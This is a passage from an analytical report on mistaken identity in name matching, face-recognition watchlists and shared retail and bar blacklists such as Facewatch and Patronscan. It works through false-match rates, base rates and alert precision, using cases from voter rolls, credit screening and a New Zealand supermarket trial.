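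Most of the evidence for this match comes from the rarity of the surname. In this example one adult in 20,000 is called Denham, but more than 2.4 million people in the 2010 US census were called Smith, a little under 0.8 percent of the population. If the organiser and the dentist were both called Clare Smith, the surname would add 6.9 points instead of 14.2. The probability of a correct match would drop from 89 percent to about 5, even though the employee would have the same kind of evidence, a full name and a matching age.

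Even the 89 percent is probably too high. The method assumes that coincidences in different fields are independent, but first names go in and out of fashion. Someone called Clare is more likely than a random adult to be about the right age, so a matching age adds less than 2.2 points. Similarly, a father and son with the same name may well share an address.

### Sharing a name and a birthday

CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an opinion from the US consumer finance regulator, warns that thousands or even tens of thousands of Americans can have the same first and last name. It cites a study that found more than 30,000 people called James Smith, and a court's figure of over 125,000 David Smiths. The court's figure looks too high, since it would mean that roughly one in ten male Smiths is called David, but even a fifth of it would be about 25,000 people.

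The risk of a mistaken match varies by ethnic group. The 26 most common surnames among Hispanic Americans cover a quarter of that population, whereas it takes 319 surnames to cover a quarter of non-Hispanic white Americans. Black and Asian Americans are also more likely to share surnames. Matching by name will therefore confuse people in these groups with one another more often, even before face recognition software is used.

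Even a full date of birth may not distinguish between people with the same name. Suppose 500 people share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,915 days. They form 124,750 pairs (500 × 499 ÷ 2), and each pair has a 1 in 21,915 chance of sharing a birth date, so about 5.7 pairs should share one. If one of the 500 is on an exclusion list, the chance that at least one of the others has the same birth date is a little over 2 percent. If the person on the list is one of 30,000 James Smiths, the chance is about 75 percent.

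Birth dates are not spread evenly, which makes false matches more likely. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) studied the records of Americans who voted in 2012 and found that women called June were often born in June, and that Josefinas were often born on 19 March, the name's feast day. Election officials also sometimes enter the first of a month when they don't know the real date. About 14 percent of the records had a birthday on the first of a month, compared with an expected 3 percent. Two records may therefore both show 1 January only because officials entered it as a placeholder.

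### Voters who seemed to vote twice

The 2 percent figure is the likelihood that a given person has a double. The share of matches that are wrong is a different number and can be far higher. The best measurement of that share comes from elections.

The Interstate Crosscheck Program was a group of US states that compared their voter rolls. It flagged any two registrations in different states that had the same first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 it handled more than 45 million records and flagged over a million. Goel and colleagues obtained the 100,140 pairs it sent to Iowa that year, with a record of whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers in each pair matched. Two different people have only a one in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so the digits are a good test of whether both registrations belong to the same person.

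Both states had the digits on file for 34,900 of the pairs. The digits differed in 8,913 of these, or 26 percent, which means those pairs had joined two different people, though a few may have been one person with a mistyped number. In the 2014 data, the digits differed in 30 percent of such pairs. For the remaining 65 percent of the 2012 pairs, at least one state lacked the digits, and an official would have had little besides the name and the date to compare.

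The researchers then looked only at pairs in which both registrations had been used to vote. There were 1,483 of these apparent double votes in 2012, and the digits agreed in seven. The same matching rule was wrong for 26 percent of apparent double registrations and 99.5 percent of apparent double votes.

The starting value differed between the two cases, though the names and birthdays were equally informative. Americans often move to another state and leave an old registration behind, so true duplicate registrations are common. But hardly anyone votes twice, so nearly all the matches that suggest double voting are coincidences. When an arena searches its ticket sales for banned customers, most matches on name and birth date will be right if banned fans keep trying to buy tickets, but a large share will be other people if banned fans mostly stay at home.

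Indiana had told local officials to cancel the older of two matching registrations. Goel and colleagues estimated that this would impede more than 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. This ratio doesn't measure mistaken identity, because it comes from pairs in which the Social Security digits agreed, so the match had very probably found the right person. Even when officials linked the records correctly, cancelling the older registration could impede a legitimate vote if the person still used it.

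The underlying record can also be wrong. Before the 2016 election, a television station reported that Charles Jeter, a state legislator in North Carolina, had voted in two states in 2004. His mother had signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old registration instead of her own. The registration was Jeter's, so comparing names and birth dates would not have exposed the mistake. Goel and colleagues calculated that clerks' errors in 1.3 percent of voting records would explain nearly all the apparent double votes in the country. A shop creates the same kind of record when it files a theft under the wrong customer's name.

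### A car buyer on a "terrorist list"

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife had agreed on the price of a Nissan in Dublin, California, when the dealer ran a credit check. The salesman then refused to sell Ramirez the car, saying he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it in her own name. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in his case, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), explains that TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, sold businesses an extra service that compared only customers' first and last names with a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom it is generally illegal to do business.

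The credit report contained enough information to clear him. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in the same case, *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), the report gave his birth year as 1976 and included the birth dates of the two listed men whose names supposedly matched his, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. Under the Splink guide's values, a birth date that doesn't match should lower a match's score by more than 5 points. Neither TransUnion's software nor the salesman made that deduction.

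TransUnion relied on the name alone only for this list. For tax liens and bankruptcies, it also checked at least one other detail, such as an address or birth date. The software at first accepted similar names too, so a Cortez could match a Cortes. After a customer named Sandra Cortez won a lawsuit, the company began to require an exact name match, which cut the false positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

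Despite the tenfold improvement, the company could not show that any of its alerts had been correct. The court's 0.5 percent is presumably a share of the people checked. If so, a million credit checks would still produce about 5,000 false alerts, and possibly no true ones, because people on the Treasury's list seldom apply for a car loan in California. Crosscheck had the same problem, because double voters are also rare. When the people on a list hardly ever turn up, most alerts can be wrong even if the false positive rate is low.

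Between January and July 2011, TransUnion notified 8,185 people by letter, after they had requested their credit files, that their names were potential matches. In the same period, it sent the reports of 1,853 of them to possible lenders. More people than this must have had false alerts, since most people never ask to see their file.

Companies that screen job applicants have been accused of the same mistake. According to the CFPB, one company settled a case in 2014 after regulators alleged that it had used names alone to tell employers whether applicants were on a sex-offender register. In 2019 another settled allegations that it had matched criminal records to applicants using a name plus either a birth date or an address, which the bureau still considered too risky for people with common names. Neither case produced an error rate. The CFPB withdrew its 2021 opinion against name-only matching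 in May 2025, but the risk of confusing people who share a name remains.

Checking visitors against these registers at the door would be a closer comparison for an arena. Some American schools do this, but nobody seems to have published a sound measurement of how often the checks stop the wrong person.

### What a photograph proves

A picture on a website has a name attached only because somebody typed it there, so matching a photograph can still identify the wrong person, even though far fewer people share a face than a name. Grother, in slides from June 2026, illustrates this with a search database in which one face has the label "Bob on LinkedIn" and another is the third face in a picture of a royal wedding. The software compares the faces and returns the label, whatever it is.

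Some sources match names to faces more reliably than others. A law firm's staff page, like those MSG apparently used, is about as reliable as a source gets, because the firm wants clients to recognise its lawyers. A caption under a group photograph is less reliable, since it may list the names in the wrong order or leave someone out. An account's profile picture may show the owner's sister, a favourite singer or a pet. Nobody seems to have measured how often names and faces on the open web fail to match. Official collections also contain labelling errors. In a test on 12 million police mugshots, Grother lists as one cause of error that the same person sometimes appears under two identities.

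A photograph's age matters less than one might expect. Grother put his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people's and searched for it with ten algorithms. A 2021 picture of him still returned the portrait as a strong first result. The demonstration used only one man's face, and he lists children and very long gaps in time among the cases that remain hard. But a ten-year-old picture of the right adult is clearly better than a new picture of someone else with the same name.

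Faces cropped from group photographs can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel face that gets a high similarity score with a different person's face. An employee who enlarges a face from the back row of a protest photograph may therefore create an entry that matches visitors who were never at the protest.

Impostor accounts are harder still. Grother points out that faces are easy to copy from social media, conference pages and company websites. If someone who dislikes Clare Denham opens an account with her name, portrait, employer and home town, and uses it to threaten the arena, every field will match the real Clare and the Fellegi-Sunter total will be very high. But the method measures how unlikely the details are to match by accident, and here they match because one person copied them all. Each additional detail the impostor copies raises the total and makes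 the arena more certain that the account is Clare's.

### Searching the web for a face

The arena might also start with a face and look for a name. Search engines such as PimEyes, EyeMatch and Lenso find faces online that resemble the one in a photograph. Biometric Update's *NYC facial recognition startup scraping social media to identify protestors* describes a related tool, NesherAI, which a New York startup built with thousands of pictures taken from social media. In the company's video, a user submits a photograph, picks one of the possible matches and reaches an employee's profile on a company website. Betar, a group the Anti-Defamation League classes as extremist, says that it used the tool to identify pro-Palestinian protesters and that it gave names to US officials who were looking for student visa holders to deport.

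No independent test seems to give an error rate for any of these engines. NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, using photographs of people whose identities it mostly knows. A web search engine adds its own picture collection, its own cut-off for a match and whatever names appear on the pages, so an algorithm's test results don't carry over to the engine.

The size of the collection alone is a reason for caution. In Grother's examples, fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people produce a score that counts as a strong match. In a hypothetical collection of a billion other people's photographs, that could still mean up to 500 lookalikes. If the person in the picture is also in the collection, she will probably rank first. If she isn't, for example because she has never put her face online, every result is a stranger, and the first may look very convincing.

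An employee can then make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Suppose the engine returns a dentist whose page gives the name Clare Denham, and a search for that name finds a Clare Denham who once signed a petition against the arena. The name does not confirm the face result, because the employee got it from that result, and a different Clare Denham may have signed the petition. Yet the face, the name and the politics can all seem to point to one woman.

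Language models can also link accounts by comparing what people write about and how they write it. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, a model's match between two accounts is one more field. An arena needs to know how often the model wrongly matches two strangers who support the same team and complain about its owner to weight this field sensibly. An error rate measured on random pairs of accounts would be too low, because an arena would mostly be comparing people who already have a lot in common.

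Fellegi and Sunter's weights also show why an identity check at the door cannot tell two Clare Denhams apart by name. Both carry a card with that name, so m and u are both close to 1 and the agreement is worth about log₂(1), or zero points. The date of birth on the card could distinguish them, but only if the arena recorded the organiser's date of birth when it enrolled her, and a protest group's web page is unlikely to have given it.

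## Shared lists run by vendors for shops, bars and casinos

An employee who enrols the wrong Clare Denham on an arena's own list causes her trouble only at that arena. Many shops and bars instead pay a company to run a list they share with neighbouring businesses. A large part of what they pay for is warnings about people who have never been on their premises, but they also get warnings based on their neighbours' mistakes.

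### The casinos' book of cheats

Las Vegas casinos bought this kind of service long before software could compare faces. In 1967, Robert and Beverly Griffin founded Griffin Investigations, a detective agency that sold casinos a book of photographs of suspected cheats, with their aliases and known companions. The book also included card counters, who keep track of the cards already dealt and bet more when the remaining ones favour the player. Counting cards in one's head is legal in Nevada, although cheating is a felony. Casinos may turn away both kinds of player, so floor managers had little reason to care whether someone in the book was a cheat or a card counter.

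By most accounts, Griffin identified members of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology blackjack team by looking through the university's yearbooks, much as MSG apparently looked through law firms' websites.

The difference between counting and cheating mattered in a defamation suit that two professional gamblers, James Grosjean and Michael Russo, brought against the agency. They argued that Griffin had told casinos they were cheats and that guards had detained them as a result. They won in 2005, and Griffin filed for bankruptcy protection that September. The case concerned only two people, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate for the rest of the book. It suggests that such errors last because the casinos paid Griffin so that they wouldn't have to investigate players themselves.

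### How a shopper gets on Facewatch's list

Facewatch supplies face recognition to British shops including Sainsbury's, B&M, Home Bargains and Sports Direct. Under Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, a shop may list anyone it reasonably suspects of an unlawful act, on the evidence of a witness or a security camera, even if the person hasn't been arrested or convicted. The employee who uploads the entry must add a formal witness statement explaining what happened and why this person seems responsible. Facewatch says it reviews every incident before accepting it.

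The system keeps every shopper's face for up to seven days so that staff can list someone after an incident. A manager who notices an empty shelf on Friday can look back to Tuesday and list a customer whom no one asked for a receipt. Facewatch's reviewers depend on what the shop sends them. If the shop sends a clip of a woman putting a bottle of gin in her bag, they can't tell whether she paid for it a minute later unless the shop also sends footage from the till.

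Facewatch has narrowed its criteria. Its policy once let shops list people for anti-social behaviour, which included begging, street drinking and vagrancy, according to Big Brother Watch's *Shops’ use of live facial recognition*. The campaign group complained to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in July 2022 about Facewatch and a supermarket chain that used it.

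In its letter closing the investigation the following March, the ICO (2023) listed eight provisions of data protection law that it had told Facewatch the company was breaching, including those on fairness, data retention and children. It took no regulatory action because Facewatch had made or promised changes. The published letter redacts the changes, but Bonner (2023), a deputy commissioner at the ICO, wrote in a blog post that they included concentrating on repeat offenders and people who commit significant offences, and keeping vulnerable people off the list. Facewatch's own notice refers only to unlawful acts and doesn't mention the limit to repeat or significant offenders.

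Facewatch then advertised that the ICO had found it "fully compliant" with the law. In May 2023 an ICO lawyer wrote that such statements were misleading and asked the company to stop making them. Facewatch apologised and stopped. The ICO had looked at certain aspects of the service at one point in time. As far as the published documents show, it had not tested a sample of entries, so the outcome is weak evidence of how many people are on the list by mistake.

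The ICO's letter calls the product a "shared national facial recognition watchlist", but Facewatch says a shop gets alerts only about people reported "in a defined area relevant to the subscriber and the crime committed". These descriptions can both be true if there is one national database and each shop receives alerts from part of it. Facewatch's notice gives no distances for these areas. The company decides which alerts each shop receives, and its website presents this as a benefit to customers, who "don't have to worry about the responsibility of taking the sharing decision".

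When a listed person walks into a second shop, staff receive pictures of the face, a percentage showing how similar they are, the type of offence and any warning, such as one for violence. They don't see the witness statement, because a subscriber can open only the incidents it has uploaded. Facewatch says it shares the minimum necessary, which is sensible for privacy but means the employee deciding whether to throw someone out can't see how good the evidence is.

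A Facewatch entry lasts up to 12 months from the person's last recorded incident, or two years if an incident involved a weapon, an assault causing injury or a threat of either. The company removes an incident after a finding of no crime, a not-guilty verdict or an end to proceedings. This helps only people whose cases reach the police or a court, not those whom a shop lists but never reports.

### Flags at the bar door

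Patronscan, a product of the Canadian company Servall Data Systems, uses a kiosk at the entrance to scan a customer's identity card, check whether it looks genuine and take a photograph. Reporters often call this face recognition, but the company denies it. It says in Patronscan's *Articles Media Requests* that door staff use the photograph to compare the customer with the card, though some other countries may require facial comparison features.

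If that is right, Patronscan identifies people by their documents, so someone who only looks like a banned customer won't set off an alert. Borrowed documents are a more likely problem. If a 19-year-old gets in on her older sister's driving licence and starts a fight, the bar may flag the sister.

The Markup (2024) reported that Patronscan claimed 2,000 venues in 200 cities, and SanDiegoVille (2025), a local news site, reported the company's count of flagged customers as more than 50,000. A company spokesman told CBS News that a bar's manager or owner can flag someone. Patronscan says the grounds in most places are violence, assault, sexual assault, damage to property, fraud and theft. Since 2019, California has restricted the grounds to fraud, "abuse" and material misrepresentation, so who can be flagged there depends a good deal on how broadly a bar owner interprets "abuse".

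The evidence for a flag is the bar's own report, as SanDiegoVille points out, and no conviction is required. Facewatch at least asks for a written statement and says its staff read it. It is unclear whether anyone outside the bar reviews a flag in this way before other bars see it.

Patronscan also limits the damage by keeping most flags private. Only the bar or ownership group that placed a private flag can see it, and it can last up to five years. A flag that other venues can see lasts at most one year. In July 2026, 82 percent of flags were private, according to Patronscan's *San Francisco Standard June 2026 Media Response* (2026). If the total was still around 50,000, roughly 9,000 flags were visible outside the bar or ownership group that placed them.

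The doorman at another bar learns little from a flag. It may indicate an earlier incident, a restriction on entry or a venue's note, according to Patronscan's *How to Handle Flagged IDs*. In its sales material, Patronscan tells bar owners that they no longer have to telephone the bar down the street about a problem customer, share incident reports with a competitor or even know who else is on the network. It adds that decisions now take three seconds.

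Phoning another bar about a customer was a nuisance, but it let the second bar ask what the customer had done. A manager can discount a complaint like "he was rude to my brother", but will give a flag on a screen the same weight whoever placed it.

### One wrong entry at many doors

Suppose a supermarket lists Clare Denham by mistake. She shops there once a week and goes to other subscribing shops nearby three times a week, and the software recognises a listed face nine times out of ten. If the supermarket keeps the entry to itself, she sets off about 47 alerts a year. If it shares the entry with the other shops, she sets off about 187, and three quarters of them go to staff who have never seen the evidence against her. (The figures are invented, but the ratio depends only on where she shops.)

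Repeated alerts can also make an entry seem more reliable than it is. Suppose nine entries in ten are right, and a guard has seen alerts for the same woman on five different days. The software would recognise her equally well if she had never stolen anything, so the alerts are not evidence of guilt, and the chance that her entry is right is still 90 percent. A guard who treats each alert as new evidence, three times as likely for a thief as for an honest customer, will multiply the odds of 9 to 1 by three five times and reach 2,187 to 1, which is near certainty.

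If anything, five visits on which nothing went missing should make the guard doubt the entry. But Facewatch keeps its alerts for only a few days, for good privacy reasons, and nobody files an incident report when a customer just buys her groceries, so the list has no record of even a year of honest shopping.

A wrong entry can lead to new incidents that seem to confirm it. A guard at the second shop tells Clare to leave, she refuses and raises her voice, and the guard reports threatening behaviour. Her entry now contains incidents from two companies, and the later incident has restarted the 12-month period. This looks like a pattern to a reviewer, although the quarrel would not have happened without the original mistake.

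Sharing a list also makes it more useful to someone with a grudge. A guard can already keep a neighbour out of the shop where he works, but if he gets her onto a shared list, he can have other companies' guards turn her away too. In May 2026 a former security guard alleged that malicious entries occur. This single account doesn't show how common they are, and people who make false entries are unlikely to admit it.

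To make such an entry, a guard has to give a false account in a formal statement, which Facewatch reviews. The company also warns that anyone who uploads improper data could face a fine or censure from the regulator. These safeguards probably deter a guard acting on impulse, but they would work less well against one who submits a plausible story with a clip in which the neighbour happens to put something in her bag.

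Big Brother Watch (2023) objects that shop employees create the entries with no criminal threshold, and that Facewatch gets no police information that might expose mistakes. Requiring a criminal conviction would be a much better safeguard, but it would leave the list nearly empty because few shop thefts end in one. More practically, Facewatch could pick a few hundred entries at random and ask the shops for the complete footage, as California's auditor did with police files. The published results would be better evidence of the list's accuracy than policies are.

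### Whether shared lists reduce crime

Shops and bars have good reasons to want these lists. The British Retail Consortium, a trade body, estimated that shop workers suffered more than 2,000 incidents of violence and abuse a day in the year to August 2024. Someone who punches a cashier can walk into another shop two streets away, where nobody knows him. A shared list warns the staff there about him before he reaches the till, which training cannot do.

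The figures companies offer in support are weaker than the argument. Sainsbury's says 90 percent of the people the system identifies don't come back, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). Some of them would not have come back anyway, and others may now steal from a shop without cameras. An innocent customer who is too humiliated to return also counts as a success.

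Patronscan says its data show that less than 1 percent of customers cause 95 percent of violent incidents, but this doesn't establish its conclusion that the same people cause trouble again and again. If a bar has 10,000 customers and 50 fights in a year, each started by a different person, then half a percent of customers cause all of the violence without anyone doing it twice. Banning each person after their first fight would have prevented none of the others. To support its claim, the company would need to show how many incidents involve someone with an earlier one.

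Several bars in Wellington, New Zealand, said that violence fell after they brought in Patronscan, according to the law firm Dentons. A manager at The Mix, a bar in San Francisco's Castro district, said that there had been no fights since it began using the system and that theft and vandalism were down. The scanners may have helped, but bars tend to buy them after a bad spell, when things would often have improved anyway, and neither account compares these bars with similar ones that had no scanner.

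Independent evidence is scarce and mixed. In the Foodstuffs North Island supermarket trial, an outside evaluator compared stores with and without face recognition and estimated that it reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16 percent. However, the trial stores did not share their watchlists with one another, so the result supports using face recognition to enforce a store's own list but can't show that sharing entries adds any benefit.

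The evidence on linked ID scanners is less encouraging. Nightclubs in Geelong, Australia, began installing them in 2007. *Dealing with Alcohol-Related Harm and the Night-Time Economy* (2012), by Peter Miller and colleagues, found that Geelong's measures against drunken violence did not clearly reduce harm, whereas earlier closing times in Newcastle, another Australian city, seemed to work. Geelong tried several measures at once while its nightlife was changing, so the scanners may have had a small effect that the study could not detect.

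Identifying a violent person doesn't always protect staff, which limits what any list can do. A man allegedly attacked a door worker at the Midnight Sun, in the Castro, when she tried to keep him out. *Three Castro Bars Raise Privacy Concerns With Facial Recognition Cameras* (Barmann, 2026), on the local news site SFist, suggested that a Patronscan flag might have helped her. But SFist reported two months later that she had recognised him on sight as someone violent. She needed a colleague beside her, because a flag would have given her no new information.

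### Supermarkets expand while two bars stop

Shared lists spread quickly in Britain in 2026. Sainsbury's had tried Facewatch at two branches, in Sydenham and Bath. By 1 July it was using the system in 55 stores and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). Sainsbury's suspended Facewatch alerts at one London store in August, after staff there wrongly accused Matt Arnold.

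By then, Facewatch was sending more than 50,000 alerts a month across all its customers. Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, said the three mistakes The Guardian had investigated were extremely rare against more than 500,000 alerts a year, Retail Gazette reported. But those were only the cases a newspaper had found, and many other people may have been misidentified and left the shop without telling anyone.

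Facewatch has also begun to connect its list to the police. Stan (2026), in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, reported the company's plan to notify officers within an average of four seconds when one of the "worst offenders" enters a shop. By late November it was introducing the software, Facewatch Live, which can send a person's photograph to the police without that person's knowledge, according to Big Brother Watch's *TechRadar* (2026), a note on the group's press coverage. This speed could matter a great deal if the person is a real attacker with a knife, but someone listed by mistake may first be questioned by police officers expecting a dangerous criminal.

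Tesco has chosen a different system. It will use face recognition on recorded footage across 3,000 stores, together with Auror, a platform where retailers log and analyse crimes, according to Big Brother Watch's *Daily Mail* (2026). The software runs after the event, so guards don't receive alerts to stop people at the door. But it can link a face to several past thefts, and a wrong link would give an innocent customer a record of offences. Silkie Carlo, Big Brother Watch's director, called such arrangements "privatised policing systems".

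Customers in San Francisco objected, with some success, to being scanned at the door of Badlands, Toad Hall and The Mix, three bars in the Castro with a mostly gay clientele. At The Mix, a bouncer showed a Gazetteer SF reporter a screen that listed at least nine venues in the neighbourhood on the same flag network. Fight for the Future, whose Evan Greer appears in MSG's file on activists, started a petition. Greer worried less about bans than about a company holding a database of queer people that the federal government or a hacker might obtain.

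Barmann (2026) reports in *Two Castro Bars Decide to 'Pause' Use of Facial Scanning Tech* that Badlands and Toad Hall, the two bars that share an owner, announced in August that they were "pausing" Patronscan and would check cards by hand. Their director of operations, Brian Aranda, still defended the system, saying that the bars' cameras had sometimes recorded incidents involving people nobody could identify, and that entrance records could supply the names. The Mix, which had started using Patronscan after a customer assaulted its door worker, kept it.

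Much of the argument was about whether the kiosks recognise faces. The EFF, a digital rights group, thought information sharing between bars deserved as much attention, since it works without face recognition. A bar's existing flags may also stay on the network after it switches off its kiosk. Unless Badlands and Toad Hall removed their flags, a customer they had flagged in July 2026 could still be turned away at another bar the following spring.

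## Why searching a list produces false alerts, and how many

Patronscan attaches its flags to identity cards, so a person isn't flagged just for looking like a flagged customer. With a face watchlist, everyone who walks past the camera risks being mistaken for someone on the list, and each added face increases that risk.

Apple claims that its Face ID lock wrongly accepts about one stranger in a million, a figure that Grother cites in his slides. That is accurate enough for a phone, which compares each face only with its owner's. An arena that checks 18,000 visitors against a watchlist of 1,200 faces makes 21.6 million comparisons in an evening. At Apple's error rate, it should expect about 22 false alerts.

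### From one comparison to a whole list

If the false match rate (FMR) is the chance that two different people score above the threshold, each comparison has a 1 − FMR chance of correctly scoring below it. An unlisted visitor passes without an alert only if this happens with all N faces on the list. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself N times. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that it doesn't happen:

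FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

When N × FMR is well below 1, the result is very close to N × FMR. This shortcut overstates the rate when the list is long and the threshold is loose. For example, with 20,000 entries and an FMR of 1 in 100,000, NIST gets 20 percent from the shortcut and 18 percent from the full formula.

Grother calculates the false alerts for a casino that has loaded 500 cheats from the Griffin book into its software. If the false match rate (FMR) is one in a million, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 500 times that, or 1 in 2,000. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino gets five false alerts daily.

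For the arena's 1,200 faces, the same FMR gives an FPIR of 0.12 percent, so about 22 of the 18,000 visitors set off false alerts. If the arena lowers the threshold until the FMR is 0.00003, a setting Grother uses in some of his charts, the FPIR rises to 3.5 percent and about 640 visitors set off false alerts. If all the visitors arrive in the 90 minutes before a concert, the guards then get a false alert every eight or nine seconds on average. A supplier could truthfully describe either setting as more than 99.99 percent accurate per comparison.

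### How many of the alerts are right

Suppose that five listed people come to the concert and the software catches 90 percent of them, or 4.5 on average. The stricter setting then produces 4.5 correct alerts and 21.6 false ones, so 17 percent of the alerts are correct. When a guard sees an alert and has not yet compared the two pictures, the visitor is therefore probably not the listed person.

The arena can raise the threshold or shorten the list. In this table, the share of listed people caught is 90 percent except at the loosest and strictest settings, where 95 and 80 percent are guesses:

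| Watchlist | FMR | Listed people caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 faces | 0.00003 | 4.75 | 640 | 0.7% |
| 1,200 faces | 1 in a million | 4.5 | 22 | 17% |
| 1,200 faces | 1 in 10 million | 4 | 2 | 65% |
| 120 of them, picked at random | 1 in a million | 0.45 | 2 | 17% |
| 120 of them, including all five who come | 1 in a million | 4.5 | 2 | 68% |

Cutting the list at random spares 19 or 20 innocent visitors a night, but the remaining alerts are no more likely to be correct, because the cut removes correct alerts at the same rate as false ones. Precision improves only if the arena deletes entries for people who were never going to come. At most venues, those are probably old entries and entries for people such as the critic in another state who has never bought a ticket.

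Precision also depends on how many listed people turn up, which the arena doesn't control. If none do, the software still produces the 22 false alerts, and every alert is wrong. Software that performs equally well at two concerts can have a precision of 17 percent at one and zero at the other.

### Why independence is only approximate

The comparisons can't be fully independent, because all 1,200 use the same picture of the visitor. If the picture is poor, or the visitor's face resembles many others, a lot of the scores rise together.

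Differences in FMR between visitors change the total number of false alerts little. Suppose that 1 percent of visitors have an FMR of 1 in 20,000 and everyone else has one of about 1 in 2 million, so that the average is still one in a million. The arena gets 21 false alerts instead of 22, but about half of them fall on the same 180 people. Each of those people has a 6 percent chance of setting off an alert, compared with 0.06 percent for other visitors.

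Repeat visits aren't independent either. A season-ticket holder who looks like someone on the list will look like that person at the next game too. She may trigger a false alert most weeks while the people sitting around her never do.

N and the number of searches also need to be chosen carefully. If the arena follows OSAC's advice and enrols several photographs of each person, the software might search 3,600 pictures of 1,200 people. False alerts then increase, but don't triple, because a stranger who doesn't resemble one photograph of a man probably won't resemble the other two. The software may also search several frames of each visitor as she walks towards the camera, which gives it more chances to catch a listed person but also to match an innocent one.

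The FMR depends on which pairs of people the testers compared. If a supplier measured an FMR of one in a million on pairs of the same sex and similar age, as NIST specifies, the estimate of 22 is too high for an arena with a list of both men and women, because men rarely match women's photographs. The rate also differs between groups of visitors, sometimes by a large factor.

Some software doesn't make N separate comparisons. According to NIST, some developers adjust each score using the other scores from the same search, so a visitor's result depends on who else is on the list. Others arrange the templates in a network that lets the software skip most of them. With some of these products, the FPIR stays roughly flat as the list grows. Deleting a person from a network of templates may not be simple, however.

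Operators often know none of this about their own systems, because they use the threshold their supplier recommends, which the supplier calibrated on its own pictures. NIST advises operators to test the installed system themselves, including with large batches of searches run offline. An arena could measure its FPIR directly, without the formula, by searching a few hundred thousand faces of people known not to be on its list and counting the matches.

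### Seven months in 25 supermarkets

The best field measurement so far comes from Foodstuffs North Island's trial, which New Zealand's privacy commissioner examined in a 2025 inquiry. The trial produced 1,742 alerts, 534 of them unconfirmed. That averages one alert per store every three days, and one unconfirmed alert about every ten days. The hypothetical arena gets more false alerts in a night than one of these stores got in the whole trial.

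The alerts had a precision of 69 percent if staff judged every one correctly, and even allowing for some mistakes, their precision was far above the arena's 17 percent. Much of the difference is probably because people who steal from a supermarket tend to go back to it, which gave each store an average of 48 confirmed alerts in seven months. Each store also searched only its own list, which kept N small.

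The cameras made about 43,000 scans per store per day, which must be many times the number of customers. If we guess that they scanned each shopper ten times per visit, there was at most one false alert for every 42,000 visits. The arena's FPIR of 0.12 percent is about one in 830.

The wrong person was approached nine times, or about once for every 194 alerts. The effect of raising the threshold from 90 to 93 percent can't be measured from the trial's totals, because they cover all seven months together.

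Many people would accept nine mistaken approaches in exchange for the 16 percent reduction in serious harmful behaviour that the outside evaluator estimated. But the stores had two advantages. Their own cameras had filmed the listed people during an incident, and those people kept coming back. An arena that lists lawyers or protesters from websites has neither advantage, so it should expect lower precision and a smaller benefit.

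### What "99.98 percent accurate" could mean

Facewatch gives a much better figure for its British shops. According to a May 2026 Retail Gazette article, the company said its system was 99.98 percent accurate and had sent more than 50,000 alerts "last month", presumably April.

The 99.98 percent figure is consistent with very different numbers of false alerts. If the remaining 0.02 percent is the share of alerts that are wrong, Facewatch sends about ten wrong alerts a month. If it is the share of unlisted shoppers who set off an alert, the number depends on how many faces the cameras scan. Ten million scans a month would produce 2,000 false alerts, or 4 percent of the 50,000 monthly alerts. A hundred million would produce 20,000, or 40 percent.

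The figure can't plausibly be the share of single comparisons that the software gets right. If it were, the FMR would be 0.02 percent, and for a list of 1,200 faces the formula would give an FPIR of 21 percent. Shops would be stopping about one honest customer in five.

Nick Fisher, Facewatch's chief executive, compared the three mistakes that The Guardian had investigated with a year's total of 500,000 alerts, which suggests that the 0.02 percent refers to alerts. If so, about 100 alerts a year would be wrong. But three mistakes in 500,000 alerts would be an accuracy of 99.9994 percent, so the 99.98 percent must have another basis. In the statements that Retail Gazette quotes, neither Facewatch nor Sainsbury's explains how the figure was measured, or whether it describes alerts before or after a person has checked them.

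The New Zealand trial gives some reason to doubt Facewatch's number. About 31 percent of the trial's alerts went unconfirmed, some 1,500 times the 0.02 percent that the number would imply. The gap would shrink if Facewatch removes bad matches before shops see them, or if many of the unconfirmed alerts in New Zealand were correct. A fairer comparison uses only the trial's nine wrong approaches, or one for every 194 alerts. At that rate, 50,000 alerts a month would lead to nearly 260 wrong approaches. The two systems use different lists and thresholds, so this is not an estimate for Britain, but it shows how much better than the supermarkets Facewatch would have to do to match its number.

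The company could settle the matter by publishing, for one month, how many different shoppers its cameras scanned, how many alerts it sent, and how many of those alerts proved wrong when someone checked the footage.

### Good portraits and pictures from a doorway

Face recognition is now extremely accurate on good photographs. Grother told an audience of engineers in June 2026 that a search "will succeed 100% of the time" if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the enrolled photograph is not too old, and the picture is free of manipulation and serious quality problems. He added exceptions for twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and differences between groups.

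False matches can also be rare. In one of its tests, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 percent of searches by unlisted Eastern European women return a match from a collection of almost 350,000 people. NIST calculates an FMR of about 6 in 100 million for that group. If that rate applied to all its visitors, the arena would get one or two false alerts a night instead of 22. But most algorithms produce more false matches for some other groups.

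For those searches, NIST uses visa application photographs, which an attendant took with a dedicated camera in good light, with the sitter facing forward and not wearing glasses. It searches them against border-crossing photographs, which are of medium quality, with some faces turned, badly cropped or badly exposed. Getting a good photograph is harder at a doorway than in either of those settings, because people look down at their tickets, wear hats and walk behind taller people, and nobody asks them to retake a bad picture.

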